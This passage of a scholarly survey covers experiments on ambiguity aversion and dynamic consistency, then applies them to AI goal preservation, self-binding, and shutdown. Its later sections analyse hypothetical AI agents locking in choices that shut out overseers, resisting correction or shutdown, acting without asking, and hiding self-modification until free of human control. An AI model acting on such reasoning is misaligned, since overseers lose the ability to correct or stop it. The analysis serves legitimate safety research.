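A dynamically consistent subject answers questions 3 and 4 the same way as questions 1 and 2. A consequentialist picks the same colour in questions 3 and 4, which differ only in what green pays. An ambiguity-averse subject picks "blue or green" in question 1 and yellow in question 2, and so cannot be both dynamically consistent and consequentialist.

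Dominiak and colleagues also asked how strongly subjects preferred each answer, and dropped six who reported no preference at least once. Of the other 84, 46 were ambiguity averse, 32 were neutral and 6 preferred the unknown chances. Forty of the 46 ambiguity-averse subjects violated dynamic consistency and 11 violated consequentialism, including 5 who violated both. Of the 35 who did not violate consequentialism, 29 chose yellow in both later questions, which fits prior-by-prior updating, and 6 chose blue, which fits maximum-likelihood updating.

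Part of the gap between 40 and 11 comes from the design. Of the four possible pairs of later answers, one matches the earlier answers and two pick the same colour twice. Someone answering at random would therefore violate dynamic consistency 75 per cent of the time and consequentialism 50 per cent of the time. The ambiguity-averse subjects violated dynamic consistency more often than this (87 per cent) and consequentialism much less often (24 per cent). Both differences from random choice are statistically significant when the six subjects who preferred unknown chances are included.

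Indifference could also produce false reversals. A subject who thinks yellow and blue equally likely has no reason to prefer either answer to any of the four questions, and may look ambiguity averse by accident. But random answers would produce as many subjects who appear to prefer unknown chances as subjects who appear to avoid them. Even if all six subjects who preferred unknown chances answered at random, we would expect only about six of the 46 ambiguity-averse subjects to have done so.

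A more serious problem is that the subjects only imagined the news. They answered all four questions on one sheet, and each question had its own draw. If the ball for question 3 or 4 was green, the experimenters drew again until they got another colour. Green could therefore never pay in those two questions, so both offered the same bet. A subject who liked "blue or green" because green was a hedge had no earlier hedge to take into account when answering them, so consequentialism was easier to satisfy here than in the original urn problem.

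### A real signal and a five-cent cost

In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2020), Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues gave 157 subjects in Rotterdam a real signal. Subjects could win €10 on top of a €5 fee. Each made four decisions, and an envelope drawn at the start contained the one that would count.

The first two decisions measured attitudes to ambiguity with a bag of 100 cards, of which 33 were red and 67 were blue or yellow. Another participant had secretly chosen the mix of blue and yellow. Someone who treats those two colours alike gives each a 33.5 per cent chance, so choosing red costs 5 cents on average. This small cost keeps subjects who are indifferent to ambiguity from choosing red and looking ambiguity averse.

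The second bag held 200 numbered cards, half odd and half even. Each half had 33 red cards and 67 blue and yellow cards, in the same unknown mix. In the third decision, subjects chose one colour to bet on if the card was odd and one if it was even. Betting on blue for odd and yellow for even hedges against the unknown mix. If M odd cards are blue, 67 − M even cards are yellow, so this plan wins on exactly 67 of the 200 cards. Betting on red for both wins on 66.

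The subjects then learned whether the card was odd or even and chose a colour again. This information removes the hedge, because a bet on blue when the card is odd depends on the unknown mix. Comparing this choice with the plan tests dynamic consistency. Comparing it with the first bet on a single colour tests consequentialism, since that bet had the same odds but no earlier plan or forgone payoff. The second comparison assumes that subjects viewed the two bags alike, although different participants had filled them.

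| Violated | Ambiguity averse, Dominiak and colleagues | Neutral, Dominiak and colleagues | Ambiguity averse, Bleichrodt and colleagues | Neutral, Bleichrodt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic consistency | 87% | 34% | 47% | 21% |
| Consequentialism | 24% | 25% | 26% | 21% |
| Number of subjects | 46 | 32 | 51 | 66 |

In both experiments, about a quarter of subjects violated consequentialism whether or not they were ambiguity averse. Violations of dynamic consistency were much more common among the ambiguity averse. The violations among ambiguity-neutral subjects give a rough estimate of how much inconsistency is unrelated to ambiguity, and the amount appears substantial.

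The 47 per cent in Rotterdam is probably too low. Forty-three of the 157 subjects planned to bet on red for both kinds of card, which is worse than the hedge by one card. If they stayed with red after the signal, they counted as dynamically consistent even though they had never chosen the hedge. Eighteen of the 19 ambiguity-averse subjects who seemed to satisfy both conditions did this. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest that they took a shortcut, because it is easier to see that red has known odds than that the hedge does. If we don't count them as consistent, only 9 of the 51 ambiguity-averse subjects were dynamically consistent.

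The best evidence comes from the 22 ambiguity-averse subjects who chose the hedge. After the signal, 17 of them switched to red. Only two of the neutral subjects who had chosen the hedge, about 10 per cent, switched to red. Many other neutral subjects swapped blue for yellow or the reverse, but they may have been indifferent between those colours. A mistake cost subjects only about 5 cents, so some may have been careless, but carelessness would not explain why ambiguity-averse subjects switched to red much more often than neutral ones.

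Paying subjects for one randomly chosen decision can let them hedge, because they may combine their decisions into a single compound bet, as *Randomize at your own Risk* points out. With the first Rotterdam bag, suppose someone bets on blue in the first decision and on "red or yellow" in the second. If each decision is equally likely to count, the overall chance of winning is 1/2 whatever the bag's mix. An ambiguity-averse subject who reasons this way would look like someone who prefers ambiguity. Only 12 of the 157 subjects showed that preference, so this problem probably affected few subjects.

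The experiments differ on how common ambiguity aversion is. It described 55 per cent of the subjects in Mannheim and 32 per cent in Rotterdam, where it cost 5 cents. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) finds that people's choices fit expected utility as well when the odds are unknown as when they are known. Confusion also affects people's choices, but it does not seem to be the source of ambiguity aversion. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) found that subjects did not fully understand the problem, but that further explanation moved their choices towards the predictions of ambiguity-aversion models. This is some evidence against Al-Najjar and Weinstein's view that the Ellsberg choices are a misapplied habit.

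### Two opposite answers about foresight

Neither experiment could show whether people foresee their reversals. The Mannheim subjects gave all their answers at once, and the Rotterdam subjects did not know they would choose again after the signal.

Georgalos (*Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity*, 2020) told subjects in advance that news was coming. The 58 subjects watched 20 balls in three colours tumbling in a transparent blower, too fast to count. In each of 60 problems, they divided 9 to 110 tokens among the colours, which each paid a different amount per token. They then learned that the drawn ball was not one of the colours, lost their tokens on that colour, and could move the rest between the other two. The news was hypothetical until the end, when the experimenters played one problem for money.

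In this design, resolute and naive subjects first divide their tokens in the same way. After the news, resolute subjects keep that division, while naive ones change it. Sophisticated subjects foresee the later move and allow for it in their first division. In one worked example, a naive ambiguity-averse agent moves its tokens towards an equal split after the news, while a sophisticated one starts closer to an equal split and moves away from it.

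Georgalos fitted a model of each type to each subject's choices, allowing for random noise. The models use a weighted average of the worst and best expected utility over a set of priors, so they also cover people who like ambiguity. A subject counted as an expected-utility maximizer unless another type fitted significantly better at the 1 per cent level.

In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues (2023) used a similar method with 58 paid students in Bari. In each of 35 problems, students divided 40 tokens, worth €20, between left and right. A random move then selected one side, and they divided the tokens on that side between left and right again. Animated boxes of coloured squares gave them a rough idea of the odds.

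| Best-fitting type | Georgalos | Caferra and colleagues, paid subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 28 | 33 |
| Sophisticated | 18 | 1 |
| Naive (or "myopic") | 9 | 3 |
| Resolute | 3 | 21 |

The first study suggests that, among people who did not maximize expected utility, most plan around their later choices, and the second suggests that most stick to their original plan. The two numbers for the naive type are less comparable than they look, because the naive type in the first study makes a full plan and then revises it, while the myopic type in the second treats each stage as if it were the last.

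The evidence for resolute behaviour in Bari is weak. Caferra and colleagues tested their method on simulated subjects whose types they knew, and it misclassified 38 per cent of expected-utility maximizers as resolute. It classified 21 of the 58 students as resolute, close to the 22 or so we would expect if all of them had maximized expected utility. The method also misclassified 30 per cent of simulated sophisticated subjects as resolute.

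The near absence of sophisticated subjects is harder to dismiss. Based on the simulations, the method should have found about 11 if their share had been the same as in the first study. But the fitted models contain very little ambiguity. In a typical estimate, a true probability of 40 per cent can vary only between 38 and 42 per cent. With such a narrow range, sophisticated and expected-utility subjects behave almost identically, and the method favours expected utility because that model has fewer parameters.

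The first study also has weaknesses. When Georgalos added a type that maximizes expected utility but whose attitude to risk changes after the news, it fitted 17 per cent of subjects best, and the sophisticated share fell from 31 to 24 per cent. Of the 30 subjects who did not maximize expected utility, only 16 were ambiguity averse, and the other 14 liked ambiguity. We therefore cannot infer from the 18 sophisticated subjects how many *ambiguity-averse* people foresee their reversals. These subjects also had no chance to commit to later choices in advance, so Georgalos inferred their foresight from how they divided their tokens.

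### Would people pay to bind themselves?

The closest thing to a price comes from an experiment on information. Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020), in *A Test of Information Aversion*, showed 115 subjects in Heidelberg two urns with the same known facts. Each held 21 balls:

- 5 green balls marked 1;
- 5 blue balls marked 2;
- 11 balls that were either green and marked 3 or blue and marked 4, in an unknown mix.

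With the first urn, subjects could bet on "1 or 2" or on "3 or 4". A win paid €10 and a loss €4, and the chances of winning were exactly 10/21 and 11/21. With the second urn, the same bets paid €0.50 more whether they won or lost, but the experimenters had already drawn the ball and announced its colour. Knowing the colour makes the odds ambiguous. If the ball is green, for example, "3 or 4" wins with a probability anywhere between 0 and 11/16. Subjects chose a bet for each urn and then picked which of the two to keep.

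Seventy-one of the 115 subjects gave up the €0.50 to keep the bet without the news. This is roughly what the theory predicts for ambiguity-averse people. With linear utility and prior-by-prior updating, a worst-case agent that allows for between 4 and 7 balls marked 3 would need €0.48 to accept the bet with the news, and one that allows for any number from 0 to 11 would need about €1.27. But while 77 per cent of ambiguity-averse subjects gave up the money, so did 54 per cent of neutral ones, whose choice ambiguity aversion cannot explain. The experiment also used only one price, €0.50, so it did not measure how much more anyone would have paid.

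*Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion* (Kops and Pasichnichenko, 2023) reports that information can have negative value when it makes hedging impossible, and that a wish to avoid complexity does not explain the results. This supports the theory's account of why news can be unwelcome, but it does not show a demand for commitment. The subjects already knew the colour when they gave up the €0.50, so they were choosing between known and unknown odds, as in Ellsberg's original problem, and did not need to foresee anything. 43 of the 71 had made the same bet with both urns, so they had no reversal to prevent. Subjects who gave up the money were not significantly more likely to be dynamically inconsistent than those who kept it.

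Economists have let people who procrastinate pay to restrict their own later choices, for example by having tempting videos removed while they work. No published experiment appears to have let people pay to lock in a later choice under ambiguity, so nobody has directly measured the willingness to pay that the theory predicts.

An experimenter could measure how much subjects value binding themselves by offering them two of Siniscalchi's tickets, one that commits them to blue if the ball is not green and one that leaves the choice open. That value is any extra amount they would pay for the first ticket.

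## Is binding a later self the same as preserving a goal?

People in an experiment can buy a ticket that fixes a later bet, but they can't easily change the rule by which they will choose tomorrow. An artificial agent that could edit its own code might be able to. Writers on AI safety have long argued that such an agent would try to keep its utility function from changing, which is known as *goal preservation*. The urn agent's wish to bind its later self is a different incentive, although both kinds of agent act now to control what they will do later. Nothing threatens the urn agent's goal, and it can control its later self only by changing what that self would otherwise be.

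### Four things an agent could fix

Suppose the urn agent can fix one thing about its later self before it hears whether the ball is green. If it fixes nothing, it will end up with f, which is worth 1/2.

| What the agent fixes | How it does this | Value at time 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Its action | It buys a ticket that commits it to blue | 2/3 |
| Its information | It arranges not to hear about green | 2/3 |
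| Its way of updating | It will go on counting what green would have paid | 2/3 |
| Its utility function | It makes sure that it will still value 1 above 0 | 1/2 |

The first three give the agent g, but the fourth gives it nothing, because the later self that prefers red already has the same utility function as the earlier self that preferred blue. Both want to win, and they would agree on which bet to take if they knew the colour of the ball. They disagree only about how to evaluate the bets while the colour is uncertain. A hyperbolic discounter's two selves disagree about whether to take 100 today or 110 next week even though they know exactly what they would get from each.

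A goal might include more than a utility function. Siniscalchi, for example, treats attitudes to ambiguity as a matter of taste, so we could count the worst-case rule as part of what the agent wants. But the later self follows that rule too, so a lock on blue isn't needed to preserve it. The lock would preserve the agent's goal only if "goal" meant its whole initial ranking of plans, and the usual argument for goal preservation is about something narrower.

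### The argument for keeping a goal

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that advanced AI systems will try to act like rational economic agents, and that almost all of them will therefore protect their utility functions from modification. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. The robot would resist being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

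Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent has a reason now to prevent its final goals from changing, because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future. This applies only to final goals, which the agent pursues for their own sake. An intelligent agent will often revise its subgoals as it learns more.

Both writers allow for exceptions. Bostrom's include an agent that wants to become more compassionate, and one that drops part of its utility function because that part isn't worth the resources needed to store it. His example closest to the urn case is an agent that misses out on deals because nobody trusts it to keep its word. It might adopt keeping its commitments as a new final goal and let others verify the change. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* adds a system so poor that it accepts payment to promote a marketer's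 products, and a defeated military system that gives up some goals to avoid destruction.

The argument for preserving a goal compares a later self that has the present goal with one that has a different goal. If the agent has a single prior and updates by Bayes' rule, a later self with the same utility function will do what the present self would want, so changing that function can't improve things (unless the change affects how others treat the agent). The urn agent can't rely on this, because its later self will have the same goal and still choose the bet that the present self ranks lower.

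### When is self-modification harmless?

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes Omohundro's argument. At each step in the model, the agent acts on the world and also chooses what its next self will be like. The paper compares three ways the agent could evaluate these choices.

| Type of agent | Whose utility function judges the future? | Whose policy does it expect to follow? | What it does |
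|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its future self's | either | rewrites its utility function |
| Ignorant | its present self's | its present self's | may modify itself by accident |
| Realistic | its present self's | its future self's | makes only harmless changes |

In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent uses the bug. If it multiplies utility by 0.9 for each step of delay, it can then expect a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest possible total. An ignorant agent doesn't realize that the change would affect how it plays, so it has no reason to make or avoid it. A realistic agent sees that its later self would stop trying to win after the change, so it leaves its utility function alone.

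Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of each change and judges them by its current utility function. "Harmless" here means that the agent continues to do as well as it can by its original utility function. If its designers chose that function badly, the agent will keep the flawed function.

The proof assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility under a single belief. Suppose the agent considers switching to a policy that would do worse after some observation and no better after any other. That observation has a positive probability, so the switch lowers expected utility now, and the agent rejects it. The same step works for a worst-case agent with a rectangular prior set, as long as every prior gives every observation a positive probability. It fails for the urn agent. Before the news, that agent prefers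 a policy of betting on blue, although betting on red is better after "not green" and no worse after "green".

In one version of the model, the agent chooses a policy for its next self, which is a complete rule for what to do after any history. In the other, it chooses a utility function, and the next self works out the best policy for that function. Everitt and colleagues can treat the second version as a special case of the first for realistic agents, since a later self that recalculates with the same utility function will do as well as one that keeps the original policy. For the urn agent, the two versions lead to different bets. It bets on blue if it keeps its policy, but on red if it keeps its utility function and recalculates after "not green".

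### An artificial agent that disagrees with its later self

The closest study of an artificial agent in this position is about discounting. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) considers an artificial general intelligence that multiplies the value of a payoff t days away by 1/(1 + t). On Monday, it learns that it will have to choose on Tuesday between a payoff of 16 that day and one of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values these at 8 and 10, so it wants to wait for the 30. On Tuesday it values them at 16 and 15, so it takes the 16.

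If the agent can edit its utility function, it can prevent this. Let U(r_t) be the utility of the resources it uses t periods from now. The agent replaces

Σ U(r_t) / (1 + t) with Σ U(r_t) / (1 + t + m),

where m is the number of periods since it made the change. On Tuesday m is 1, so the two payments are worth 16/2 = 8 and 30/3 = 10, just as they were on Monday, and the agent waits. The original formula starts counting again from zero each day, so the agent has to rewrite its utility function in order to keep giving each date the weight it has now.

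Miller and Yampolskiy take the idea from one of Omohundro's exceptions, in which an agent changes its utility function to influence others. For example, an agent might give itself a dislike of yielding to blackmail and let potential blackmailers see the change. An agent that expects to disagree with its later selves can treat them as other agents and improve their behaviour in the same way.

The agent could also leave its utility function alone and bind its later self. It might force that self to take particular actions, reduce its intelligence and resources, or corrupt its information. A weakened later self might choose to follow the earlier plan if it knew that its predecessor had been better placed to decide and had wanted mostly the same things. This is risky, because a weakened self may make bad decisions, and it doesn't work if the agent can't say in advance what to do in each possible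 situation.

Being able to bind itself is one of six reasons that Miller and Yampolskiy give for why an agent might not rewrite its utility function. The others are:

- its designers may have prevented such changes;
- it may not want to change, either because it dislikes modifying itself or because removing the conflict would mean giving up other goals;
- it may want to hide its ability to modify itself until people no longer control it;
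- the change may take time that it could spend acquiring resources;
- it may have no reliable measure of elapsed time, since clocks run at different rates near a black hole or close to the speed of light.

Much of this applies to ambiguity. The urn agent also loses something, by its present evaluation, if its later self chooses freely, and it can also treat that self as another agent with a predictable policy. It too may be unable to change itself, or may find that it would lose more by changing than the 1/6 it would gain.

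However, the two agents have to repair different things. The discounter's conflict comes from its utility function, so it edits that function. The urn agent's conflict comes from how it evaluates bets after the news, and its equivalent of m is a record of what green would have paid. Both m and this record make the later self calculate values as the earlier self did.

Hiding information also works differently for the two agents. The discounter corrupts its later self's information to make that self less capable and more willing to defer. For the urn agent, the news itself causes the conflict, so withholding one fact removes the conflict and leaves the later self just as capable. The urn agent also avoids the problem with clocks, because its evaluation doesn't depend on how much time has passed.

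Waiting is worse for the urn agent than for a discounter. A discounter that delays the change by a day loses control of that day's choices but can still lock in later ones. If the urn agent waits until it has heard "not green", it will prefer red and no longer want the lock, so it will never bind itself.

Miller and Yampolskiy think that an AGI whose utility function emerged unpredictably would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting lead to inconsistency. This argument is weaker than it seems, since training and design don't pick discount functions at random. They also note that an agent able to borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money in a time-consistent way. Similarly, few prior sets are rectangular for any given news, but we can't infer from this how often engineers would build an agent with a non-rectangular set.

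### Which successor would the urn agent build?

Suppose the urn agent can build a successor that will hear the news and place the bet. The agent judges each possible successor at time 0, using its own prior set and utility function. No published work appears to address which successor a worst-case agent would choose, so the comparison here is a new derivation from the urn's numbers.

| Successor | Its bet after "not green" if green pays 1 | Value to the builder | Its bet if green pays nothing | Value to the builder |
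|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | red | 1/2 | red | 1/3 |
| A copy with the rectangular hull | red | 1/2 | red | 1/3 |
| An agent sure that there are 36 blue balls | blue | 2/3 | blue | 1/6 |
| A copy that values a win on blue at 1.25 | blue | 2/3 | blue | 1/6 |
| A plan-follower | blue | 2/3 | red | 1/3 |

The exact copy has the builder's utility function, prior set and updating rule. It bets on red, which gives the builder f. The copy with the hull also picks f, so the builder would pay no more for it than for an exact copy. The hull makes the successor consistent by the successor's own evaluation, which differs from the builder's.

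The plan-follower carries out whichever plan the builder judged best, either because it keeps to the plan or because it takes forgone payoffs into account. When green pays 1, the plan-follower is worth 1/6 more to the builder than an exact copy, and so is a lock on blue. The urn agent would therefore choose a successor that differs from its own later self, though it wouldn't object to the successor keeping its utility function.

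The builder might even accept a successor with a different utility function. After "not green", an exact copy values red at 2/5 and blue at 1/3, so it bets on red. If the successor instead values a win on blue at 1.25, blue is worth 1.25/3, or about 0.42, and it bets on blue. The builder still counts every win as 1, so it values the altered successor at 2/3 and the exact copy at 1/2. If it couldn't build a successor that follows its plan, it would therefore prefer one with a different goal to one that shares its own. This is a version of Bostrom's exception for commitments in which the other party is the agent's own later self.

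That kind of change works only when the builder knows what green will pay. If green pays nothing, betting on blue becomes the worse plan, but the altered successor still does it, and so does the agent that is sure of 36 blue balls. The plan-follower does well in both cases because it can take the payoff on green into account.

After the change, preservation becomes attractive. A plan-follower that counts forgone payoffs would build another plan-follower, since it doesn't expect to abandon any of its plans. An ordinary later self merely locked into blue would still prefer red and would pay to escape.

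The result depends on what the agent will hear, when it builds its successor, and whether an exact copy could toss a coin between the colours. If the news will be about red instead of green, the original prior set is already rectangular, and an exact copy is as good as a plan-follower. If the agent has already heard "not green", it would build a successor that bets on red. If an exact copy could toss a coin, the plan-follower's advantage would halve, just as the value of a lock does.

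### How strong is the case for keeping a goal?

Critics have questioned how much the standard argument shows about agents without this kind of conflict. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) tests it by drawing an agent's desires at random and asking what they would lead the agent to do. In these draws, each possible outcome is equally likely to be the one the agent prefers.

In Gallow's example, an agent will choose between prizes a and b. It can first change its desires so that it will choose a, or keep them and choose whichever prize it prefers. Gallow allows the agent to care about whether its desires change, so "a after a change" and "a without a change" are separate outcomes. The agent therefore compares a after a change with the better of a and b without a change, and it is more than 50 per cent likely to keep its desires. If its desires for the three outcomes are all drawn from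 the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the one it most prefers, so it keeps its desires two times in three.

This gives Omohundro and Bostrom limited support. Gallow finds the bias in some decisions but can't say how common those decisions are. Exceptions are also easy to construct, such as an agent that wants to push a button as often as possible when each push changes what it wants. Gallow told a critic of the paper's wider conclusions that the aim was to prove things about every decision rather than about one model. The result about keeping desires is less general, since it comes from a simple example whose mechanism Gallow expects to carry over to many others.

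The mechanism also assumes that an agent that keeps its desires will later choose the option it now prefers. If its later choice were unrelated to its present ranking, keeping its desires and changing them would each lead to an arbitrary outcome, and the chance that it kept them would fall to 50 per cent. The urn agent is between these two cases, because its later self agrees with it about many bets but not about red and blue.

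Gallow describes another agent whose desires stay fixed while its choices change, this time without any ambiguity. The agent wants only paperclips, and a predictor who is never wrong has already given it 100 if they foresaw that it would later hand over 1. Before that choice, it can give up 90 to avoid hearing the prediction. It follows *evidential decision theory*, which means that it picks the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. If it doesn't know the prediction, it will hand over the paperclip, because doing so is a sign that it has the 100. Once it knows, handing over the paperclip would only leave it with one fewer, so it will refuse, and the predictor will have foreseen that and given it nothing. It therefore gives up the 90 and ends up with 9. If it could bind itself to hand over the paperclip, it would end up with 99. Preserving its goal wouldn't help, because its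 earlier and later selves already want the same thing.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a different problem for Bostrom's argument, which needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. On one common account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. This account is hard to apply to an agent with a set of priors. A lock on blue promotes the urn agent's goal under some of its priors but not others, even though the worst-case rule favours the lock.

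Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the argument for goal preservation. They distinguish *means-rationality*, taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing those ends for good reasons. The standard argument relies only on means-rationality. But an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it when it later fails to achieve it, so it has not failed to take the required means to any goal it has at that time. On this view, an agent may well keep its goals, but instrumental rationality doesn't require it to.

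Critics reply that the mistake happens earlier. Suppose someone wants to paint a wall, which will take two days, and knows that she will no longer want to tomorrow unless she presses a button today. If she doesn't press it, she fails to take a necessary step towards a goal she still has. Defenders answer that she fails to paint the wall only tomorrow, when it is no longer her goal. But means-rationality concerns whether she takes the steps her goal requires, and she can neglect one of those today. The critics' reply seems right for any agent that judges the future by its present goal, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent does. An agent that cared only about satisfying whatever goal it had at each moment would not have this reason to press the button.

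The urn agent's reason to bind itself doesn't depend on who is right about this. It still wants to win after it hears the news, and still wants to have won when someone reveals the ball, so it doesn't lose that goal. Southan and colleagues could restate their argument in terms of rankings. After hearing "not green", the agent no longer ranks blue above red, so betting on red doesn't go against any ranking it still has. But the agent chooses whether to buy the lock before it hears the news, when it does rank blue above red, and by that ranking the lock is worth buying.

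## Would the incentive make an AI system resist correction?

The urn agent buys a lock to stop its later self from changing the bet, but the same lock may also stop other people from changing it. For an AI system, those people could include the ones responsible for correcting it or switching it off. Whether the agent wants to stop them depends mainly on what it expects their corrections to achieve.

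### An urn with overseers

This new example uses the urn's numbers. Green pays 1, and the agent will hear whether the ball is green before it bets. There is then a known probability q, independent of the ball, that overseers cancel the bet and settle it themselves. Suppose they secure a payoff of 1 whatever the ball's colour.

| What the agent does at time 0 | Value | If q = 0.1 | If q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
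| Leaves things open | q + (1 − q)/2 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Locks in blue, but overseers can undo the lock | q + 2(1 − q)/3 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Locks in blue, and nobody can undo the lock | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Shuts out the overseers without locking in a bet | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For the agent, the lock that overseers can undo is always at least as good as the other options. The agent gains (1 − q)/6 by binding its later self, and would lose q/3 by also preventing the overseers from undoing the lock. It accepts a lock that nobody can undo only if q is below 1/3 and it can't get one that overseers can undo. Its inconsistency therefore gives it a reason to bind its later self, and a lock that nobody can undo shuts out the overseers as a side effect.

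A finer lock, which the overseers could release by their own decision but not at the later self's request, may be hard to build. The later self will prefer red after "not green", so it would want to be released. If the overseers release it whenever it asks, it will always ask, and the lock will be worth no more than leaving the choice open.

An agent with this motive would also welcome some modifications. Before the news, it would give up as much as (1 − q)/6 to have the overseers modify it so that it follows its plans.

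### When the agent doubts the correction

Now suppose that the overseers secure 0 instead of 1. An agent that has locked in blue would give up as much as 2q/3 to keep them from intervening. An expected-utility agent that is sure the urn holds 36 blue balls would give up just as much, since it also values the plan to bet on blue at 2/3. Any agent that expects a correction to be harmful has this reason to prevent it, whether or not there is ambiguity.

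Ambiguity matters when the agent doesn't know how good the correction will be. Suppose it knows only that the overseers will secure between 0.4 and 1. A worst-case agent counts this as 0.4, which is less than both 2/3 and 1/2, so it wants to exclude them whether or not it can lock in blue. An expected-utility agent that uses the middle of the range, 0.7, would keep them.

This reason is static, meaning it doesn't depend on the agent changing its mind later. If we remove the news about green, the agent never abandons its plan, but it still wants to shut out the overseers. Rectangularity removes the reason to bind the later self, but an agent with the rectangular hull still wants to shut out the overseers, since its best bet is worth 1/2.

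The same pessimism can also favour correction. Suppose the agent is running a project that will yield a value between 0.2 and 1, and the overseers can stop it and secure 0.5. A worst-case agent values the project at 0.2 and wants them to stop it, while an agent that uses the middle of the range values it at 0.6 and wants to continue. If an agent knows more about what happens when it stops than when it continues, worst-case reasoning makes the agent easier to switch off.

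Overseers who are well informed but can't guarantee a win are a harder case. Suppose they have counted the balls and, after "not green", bet on whichever of red and blue is more common. Counting a green draw as a win, their chance of winning is 2/3 if there are at least 30 blue balls and up to 5/6 if there are fewer. The worst case is 2/3, the same as for a locked bet on blue, so an agent that has locked in blue is indifferent to whether the overseers can change its bet. Yet preventing them from changing it could lower the agent's true chance of winning and could never raise it. If the only lock available is one that nobody can undo, the agent prefers it to leaving the choice open for every q below 1.

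### Would an uncertain agent defer?

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, argues that uncertainty makes an AI system easier to correct. In the paper's model, a robot wants to do what a person prefers but is unsure what that is. The person can switch the robot off, and the robot can disable the switch. An uncertain robot has a reason to leave the switch alone, because the person's decision to use it is evidence about what they prefer.

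*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with Rob, an assistant that might book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks her utility from the hotel is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice will approve, and an approved booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

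Neth argues that this guarantee fails for an ambiguity-averse robot, because these agents sometimes avoid free information. Whether it fails depends on who acts after Alice answers. If her answer takes effect automatically and she knows what she wants, asking yields the value of the hotel when she would like it and 0 when she wouldn't. Asking is then at least as good as booking or not booking in every state, and so under every prior. A Rob that judges options by their worst case can therefore defer too. The problem arises when Rob hears the answer and then makes its own choice, a version of the game Neth also considers.

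Siniscalchi's example of guessing a ball's colour from a signal illustrates this case. Let the ball's colour stand for what Alice wants and the signal for what she says. Before hearing her, Rob knows that obeying her is right 80 per cent of the time, but also that it will do the opposite of what she says once it has heard her. Rob would therefore do better to make her answer take effect automatically, which raises its chance of being right from 20 to 80 per cent. In this case, the wish to bind its later self makes Rob *more* willing to accept correction.

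Neth's other objection applies even to an expected-utility robot. Suppose Rob thinks Alice's utility is between −10 and 90, so booking without asking is worth 40. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, and Rob stops asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. Ambiguity can make Rob stop sooner. If ε could be anything from 0 to 2 per cent, a Rob that assumes 1 per cent values asking at 40.09 and still asks. A worst-case Rob assumes 2 per cent, values asking at 39.68, and books the hotel without asking. This is static pessimism again, because Rob doesn't expect to change its mind later.

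*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reworks the off-switch game so that the robot learns a person's utility from their past choices. If the person chooses perfectly, the robot never does worse by deferring. If the person makes mistakes, a robot that is certain of their utility never defers, but an uncertain one may. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, robots that used a single best estimate never deferred.

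Benavoli and colleagues also consider people with incomplete preferences, who can't rank some options because they care about several things at once. If they have to choose anyway, they may choose differently each time. The robot will then take them to be less rational than they are, which weakens its reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people leave options unranked.

This argument doesn't show that an ambiguity-averse robot would defer, because the robot's uncertainty is a single probability distribution over utilities and the incomplete preferences belong to the person. The proposal for shutdown is more relevant to the urn. It would give a shutdown instruction absolute priority over any gain from the robot's task. If the overseers' interventions were shutdown instructions, an urn agent built this way would refuse a lock that nobody could undo whenever q was above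 0, because no gain on the bet could make up for the chance of disobeying.

### How strong is the case for shutdown resistance?

Arguments that AI systems will resist shutdown usually don't involve ambiguity. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems suggesting that agents that satisfy some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button. In one theorem, the agent predicts its own later choices, as a sophisticated agent does, and compares the lotteries that would follow with and without the button being pressed. If it prefers what follows without the pressing, it prevents the pressing. Such an agent may be consistent over time.

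In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that these results don't show that it is hard to build a competent agent that will shut down when continuing would cause a catastrophe. An agent may have several goals, and staying on may help with one but conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes a similar point about money: it helps with many goals, but most people don't rob banks to get it.

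Thorstad adds that a request to shut down is evidence that continuing is dangerous. The overseers in the urn example provide no such evidence, because they intervene with the same probability whatever the ball's colour. When a request is informative, worst-case reasoning can strengthen its effect. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that continuing will be catastrophic, and that overseers are between 1 and 100 times as likely to request a shutdown if it will be catastrophic as if it won't. After a request, the agent puts the chance of catastrophe between 1 and about 50 per cent. If it considers shutting down safe, a worst-case agent acts as though the chance were about 50 per cent.

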